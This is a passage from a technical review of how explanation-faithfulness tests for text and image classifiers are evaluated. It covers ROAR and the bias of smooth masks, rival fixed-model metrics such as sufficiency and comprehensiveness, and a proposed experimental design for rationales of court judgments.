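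Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) propose the same explanation for results on images in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. They note that an object is still easy to identify when a single pixel is missing. Their method, PruneGrad, switches off the neurons that contribute little to the prediction for one image and then calculates the gradient, which gives a grainy map of pixel scores. A variant produces a smooth map by taking scores from a layer inside the network and enlarging that grid of scores to the size of the image.

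Under ROAR, only the smooth variant beat Grad-CAM, an established method that also produces smooth maps. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that grainy maps leave parts of each feature for the retrained model to use, while smooth maps cover the features completely. Their comparison can't establish this, because the smooth and grainy variants also use different layers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested smoothing more directly in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method, InputIBA, searches for the parts of an input that carry the information needed for a prediction. On small images, it did slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which fits a smooth mask to the image. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness explained the gap, so they smoothed InputIBA's maps and ran ROAR again. The smoothed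 maps performed similarly to the other two methods.

MaRC optimises a smooth mask that preserves the prediction. A method of the same type was among the best under ROAR on images, but MaRC did only moderately well on court judgments.

Song and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023 and was revised in 2026, show that smooth masks can do well even when they contain no information about the classifier. They compared two ways of removing part of each photograph in a dataset of birds. One removed random single pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the resulting images:

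| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle looks like a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, although both are random.

Song and colleagues then smoothed the maps of real explanation methods with two filters: a Gaussian blur, which averages nearby scores, and a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Both use only the map, so they cannot add information about the classifier. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other filter did so in 74, counting even small improvements. The gains were largest on the bird photographs, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

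ROAD, which fills the gaps less visibly, did not solve the problem. Blurring improved its results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Song and colleagues also measured graininess, or how much the scores in each map varied between neighbouring pixels. Across explanation methods, a linear fit on graininess explained 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal rate, with smoother maps getting better results. The blurring experiments changed only the maps and usually had the same effect, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise merely because better methods happen to produce smoother maps. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting graininess alongside ROAR scores.

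Khakzar and colleagues' explanation and Song and colleagues' criticism are compatible. A smooth mask may cover a feature that the classifier used, and it may also remove useful information that the classifier never used. Both effects improve the mask's ROAR score.

### Are neighbouring words like neighbouring pixels?

On the court judgments, attention did best under ROAR, followed by ISR and then MaRC. The pattern from images would instead give spans the advantage, because their masks are less grainy. Graininess in text can be measured simply by counting the places where a mask starts or stops. MaRC's 29 spans per judgment have about 58 such boundaries and ISR's 45 spans have about 90, while 520 fully scattered tokens would have about 1,040. If text behaved like images, MaRC would therefore come first, ISR second and a scattered token-level method last.

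This comparison is rough because ROAR can break up the spans. High attention weights may also cluster, and one dataset can't establish a general pattern. Still, the court result gives no sign that smoothness helped. Song and colleagues tested only images and caution that the bias may take a different form in text.

The difference probably arises because neighbouring pixels repeat information more than neighbouring words do. This is an inference, since none of these image studies applied its smoothing test to text. Neighbouring pixels often have almost the same colour, so a new classifier can work out much of what a missing pixel showed. Removing a whole rectangle removes those neighbours too. In "the film is not good", by contrast, a classifier can't tell from the other words that "not" is missing, and masking "is" as well removes little further evidence. Smoothing an image map therefore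 tends to add pixels that belong to the same feature, whereas smoothing text scores may add articles, punctuation and paragraph numbers.

Long documents often repeat information far from where it first appears. A judgment may mention an eviction in a heading, in the account of the facts and in the applicant's complaint. A retrained classifier needs only one of these mentions.

This contrast has exceptions. If only one word of "waste of time" is masked, the other words make it easy to guess, so masking the whole phrase removes more information. The same is true of a rare word split into several tokens, because a retrained classifier may recognise it from the pieces that remain. Relative to tokens, spans should do better under ROAR when the evidence consists of fixed phrases or split words than when it consists of separate words surrounded by filler.

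Chrysostomou and Aletras did not retrain the classifier for their random baselines, so these offer only a partial comparison. Masking a random span did clearly more damage than masking random scattered tokens on only one of their four text datasets. They masked at most about a fifth of each text, but Song and colleagues found a 10-point gap on bird photographs after removing only a tenth of each image.

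The random test with retraining on the court judgments would take fairly little compute, because it needs no explanations. Researchers could mask the same number of tokens in two copies of the dataset, as random spans in one and scattered at random in the other, then train a classifier on each. They could also smooth the attention scores across neighbouring tokens before running ROAR. If accuracy fell less after masking random spans, and smoothing made attention's result worse, contiguity itself would be a disadvantage in the test. If both results were the opposite, MaRC's middling performance would need a different explanation, such as filler in its ranking or evidence that the original classifier did not use.

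## When the tests disagree, which should decide?

A fixed-model test should decide what a classifier relied on in a given document, because a retraining test measures a different classifier. But fixed-model tests also disagree with one another. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used four methods to explain one classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". On sufficiency, LIME came last and word omission, which removes one word at a time, came first. The order reversed when they measured how much of the text they had to remove, starting with the top-ranked tokens, before the predicted class changed.

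Even two versions of the same score can conflict. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods, SRA and MRP, for training hate-speech classifiers to attend to the words that people had highlighted. SRA had better sufficiency than MRP with ordinary masking (−0.013 against 0.067, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency with soft masking (0.283 against 0.145). The two methods produce different classifiers, so this is weaker evidence than a reversal between two explanations of one classifier would be.

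### Opposite rankings from one model

Shanklin and colleagues defined this kind of conflict. Two criteria are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, one rates explanation A as strictly more faithful than explanation B and the other rates B as strictly more faithful than A.

One of their constructed cases uses a model with four input features, which can stand for four words. Its rescaled output is 1 when all the words are present and 0 when none are, so the null difference is 1. Adding a word never lowers the output.

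| Rationale | Output from the rationale alone (NormSuff) | Output without the rationale | NormComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Words 2 and 3 do best on sufficiency, and words 3 and 4 do best on comprehensiveness. Words 1 and 2 do worst on both, but a third criterion, explanation infidelity, favours them. Infidelity measures how badly attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input. Removing each word on its own lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. Scores equal to those falls have zero infidelity when each change removes one word, and they rank words 1 and 2 highest. A token-level method can therefore predict the effect of removing any single word exactly and still select the two-word rationale that does worst on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

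Two criteria are rank-non-equivalent if they conflict in even a single case, so criteria that rarely conflict can still meet the definition. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how often conflicts occur in *DocXEval*. They ranked 13 explanation methods on eight datasets, using four document models, two of which also use page layout. Five faithfulness measures, including sufficiency and AOPC (which removes features in order of importance), produced strongly correlated rankings. Sensitivity-N had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other measures. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others.

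Fixed-model tests can thus agree quite well. Some of that agreement may come from shared flaws, because most of these measures replaced missing features in the same way. None of them involved retraining.

### Are some of the tests invalid?

One response to disagreement is to discard the bad tests. Saifullah and colleagues consider infidelity and monotonicity unsuitable for their setting. Their version of monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction and 0 otherwise, so slight noise made most scores 0. Infidelity gave nearly every method almost the same score.

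To judge a test, however, someone has to know which explanations are faithful. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this paradox and get around it by comparing real explanations with random ones. They define a test's diagnosticity as

D(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Each u was an explanation from LIME, word omission or a gradient method, and each v gave every token a random score. The estimate of D relies on the assumption that a real explanation is very likely to be more faithful than a random one. If the chance of the opposite is below ε, the estimate is provably off by less than ε.

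The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over three datasets with 8,000 pairs each.

| Test | How often it rated the real explanation higher |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% |
| Monotonicity, measured as a correlation | 73.3% |
| Share of text removed before the class changes | 67.6% |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% |
| Whether removing the top token changes the class | 8.1% |

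The last test scored 8.1 per cent because removing one token rarely changes the class, so most pairs tied, and a tie counts as a failure. The low score therefore does not mean that the test favoured random explanations. Monotonicity did well here as a correlation, but the yes-or-no version failed in Saifullah and colleagues' experiments, so whether a test is informative can depend on the form it takes.

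Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras ran a similar check a year later, and the normalised versions did much worse, at under 40 per cent. They also found that the results depended more on the task than on the attribution method. This kind of check can't settle which test is valid, because its results differ so much between closely related scores.

It is also a weak check, because a test could separate real explanations from random ones and still put MaRC and attention in the wrong order. In this form, it also cannot assess ROAR, because ROAR gives one result for a method on a whole dataset, not one for each pair of explanations.

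A stronger check would use models whose reasoning is known. Chan and colleagues suggest linear regression, where the faithful explanation follows from the model itself. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends their approach to explanations written in sentences, using models that researchers have edited. A test that works on a simple or edited model might still fail on an ordinary classifier.

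### Different claims need different tests

A rationale can pass one valid test and fail another without contradiction, because the tests check different claims. Highlighting "not good" could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness measures the first and sufficiency measures the second.

Taken alone, this view would let anyone defend a broken test by saying that it measures something else. It also doesn't help someone who has to choose one explanation method.

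Shanklin and colleagues add a way to choose. They argue that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement: an explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but the requirement doesn't fix what the explanation claims. The intended use has to supply the claim. They write each test in three parts:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score for the class. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with x. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison ω, and A combines the assessments into one number. They express eight existing tests in this form, including these four:

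| Test | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | Fall in the score | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Score on the rationale minus score on the full text | Mean of one value |
| AOPC | Texts with more and more top-ranked features changed | Fall in the score | Mean |
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |

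Two formulas count as the same test if, for each input, one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Normalising sufficiency or comprehensiveness therefore does not change the claim under test, because each normalised score is the same test as its raw version before clipping.

ROAR falls outside the framework because ℓ can use only the fixed model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues say that a test that changes the model needs additional structure, but they don't call ROAR invalid.

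They distinguish three possible sources of disagreement: rival ideas of what faithfulness is, different specifications of one idea, and errors in measuring a fixed specification. They attribute the differences among their eight tests to different specifications, since all eight use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation. But the tests share this standard partly because the framework admits only tests that use those outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a rival idea of faithfulness, and the framework doesn't refute it.

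Their own example shows how far an explanation's use can settle the choice. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, which divide the effect of interacting factors among them. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either interacting factor would remove the whole 4.

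If the notice is meant to help applicants correct mistakes, this is a poor choice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. When an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears important. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose is a reason to compare applicants with someone near the approval threshold, but doesn't determine how to treat interactions.

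The same gap exists for text, where "waste of time" expresses a complaint only as a complete phrase, and a long review may contain several complaints that are each enough to classify it as negative. A company may also choose whichever specification makes its explanations look best. Stating the claim and the test before seeing the results would reduce that risk.

### Matching the test to the claim

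Shanklin and colleagues' approach works well for choosing among fixed-model tests, and it extends to retraining tests when the claim is about the data.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| These words were enough for this classifier's prediction | Sufficiency, with the classifier unchanged |
| This classifier's confidence depended on these words | Comprehensiveness, with the classifier unchanged |
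| Without these words, this classifier would have predicted another class | Count of changed predictions, with the classifier unchanged |
| These words carry information about the label that the remaining text lacks | Removal and retraining |
| A model can learn the label from these words alone | Keeping only the rationale and retraining |

A lawyer who asks what the court classifier relied on in a particular judgment needs one of the first three tests. Attention's good ROAR result is more useful to someone studying the dataset, for example to find phrases that reveal the outcome. It doesn't contradict MaRC's lead on the normalised scores, because ROAR tests retrained classifiers rather than the original one.

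Namazov and colleagues ran ROAR to remove the influence of rationale length, but ROAR also replaces the classifier and the rationales, so it measures something different from the normalised scores. Recalculating those scores at equal lengths would have controlled for length without changing what was being measured.

Counting changed predictions also has a weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that a prediction is less likely to change when the classifier predicts the same class for an empty input. If the court classifier predicts "violation" by default, masking may rarely change its "violation" predictions, however good the rationale is.

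Retraining tests reveal less about the original classifier because accurate models don't always rely on the same features. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) found this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using two tables of data, on house prices and wine quality. They trained 85 models on each and kept those with an error within 15 per cent of the best. Pairs of these models disagreed about the most important feature in 10 to 12 per cent of cases according to SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and in 3 per cent or fewer according to LIME.

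The effect was weak. Most of the disagreements did not match differences in how the models responded to changed inputs, so the explanation methods may have produced some of them. These datasets had only 8 and 11 features. A court judgment has thousands of tokens and often repeats its evidence, which leaves more room for equally accurate models to differ.

### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

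*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether rationales with high sufficiency scores also help in training a model. It used four language models and six sources of data, including film reviews, hate speech and arguments. The rationales came from human annotations, so the study concerns how useful they are for learning, not whether an attribution method is faithful.

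Adding a training penalty when the model's attention differed from the human rationale raised average F1 on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained most in detecting arguments on topics it had not seen in training, where its F1 rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when the topics were the same.

Sufficiency did not reliably predict these gains. BERT tended to gain more on datasets with more sufficient rationales (correlation −0.49, negative because lower raw sufficiency scores are better), but with six data points this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other three models, the correlation was weak or absent.

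The pattern was reversed for individual examples. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of examples with the most sufficient rationales to the 10% with the least sufficient. In most comparisons, the models were more accurate on the second group. The formula probably explains part of this. Raw sufficiency is the probability of the correct label on the full text minus its probability on the rationale alone. When a model misclassifies the full text, the first probability is low, so the difference tends to be low too and the rationale looks sufficient.

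Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is a poor guide to which information a model should prioritise in training. Their results show that a fixed-model score can't replace a test of learning. But the results don't predict what ROAR would show, because the experiments guided attention on complete, unmasked texts.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

The court study changed several things at once when it moved from normalised scores to ROAR. A better comparison would start from one set of token scores and change only one thing at a time:

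1. Train the court classifier and score every token with attention, integrated gradients and LIME.
2. From each set of scores, build one rationale by top-k selection and another from the highest-scoring runs of 15 tokens. Give both the same total length, such as 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the judgment. At 10 per cent, an average judgment of 4,300 tokens would have about 29 such runs.
3. Build random baselines in both shapes, with the same lengths and the same number of spans.
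4. Mask each rationale and test the original classifier. Then train new classifiers on judgments masked in the same way and test them on the same masked documents. Repeat both tests keeping only the rationale.
5. Train five new classifiers for each condition, to measure how much results vary between runs.

This takes 240 training runs, with five runs for each combination of scoring method (three plus a random baseline), shape (two), length (three), and version (removal or keep-only). Masking the exact rationale at each length avoids turning spans into a ranking.

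For the removal tests, each rationale's result should be compared with random text of the same shape:

advantage = F1 with random text masked − F1 with the rationale masked

If masking random spans leaves an F1 of 0.60 and masking the selected spans leaves 0.50, the advantage is 0.10. Researchers should also report NormSuff and NormComp for the original classifier, since F1 and confidence can rank methods differently even before retraining.

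MaRC and ISR could then join the comparison, with the other methods matched to their length in each judgment. The possible results would point to different causes:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| MaRC's lead on the normalised scores disappears at equal length | Length produced the lead |
| MaRC keeps its lead, but spans built from token scores do no better than top-k tokens | Contiguity alone did not produce the lead, and optimising the score becomes the likelier cause |
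| Random spans do less damage than random tokens, but only after retraining | Retraining puts contiguous text at a disadvantage |
| Selected spans have a smaller advantage than top-k tokens with both classifiers | Spans contain filler or miss scattered evidence, whether or not anyone retrains |
| Selected spans have a smaller advantage only after retraining | New classifiers recover more from the text left outside the spans |
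| MaRC does well after retraining when its whole spans are masked, but badly when its top-ranked tokens are masked | The ranking caused its middling ROAR result, as Namazov and colleagues' hypothesis implies |
| Results vary more between training runs than between methods | The data do not support a ranking |

Two of these causes could operate together. The positions of the masks could also reveal the label, so researchers should train another classifier on those positions alone. If it predicts the label better than chance, a method may look worse after retraining because its mask positions revealed the label.

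None of these results would establish which words the classifier used. To know that, researchers could plant evidence, for example by adding an invented three-word phrase to most of the "violation" judgments before training. They could confirm that the classifier had learned the phrase by inserting it into other judgments and checking whether the predictions changed. In a second version, they could scatter the three words through each judgment. A working fixed-model test should rate the planted words highest in both versions. If it did so only for the phrase, or only for the scattered words, it would be biased towards that shape of explanation.
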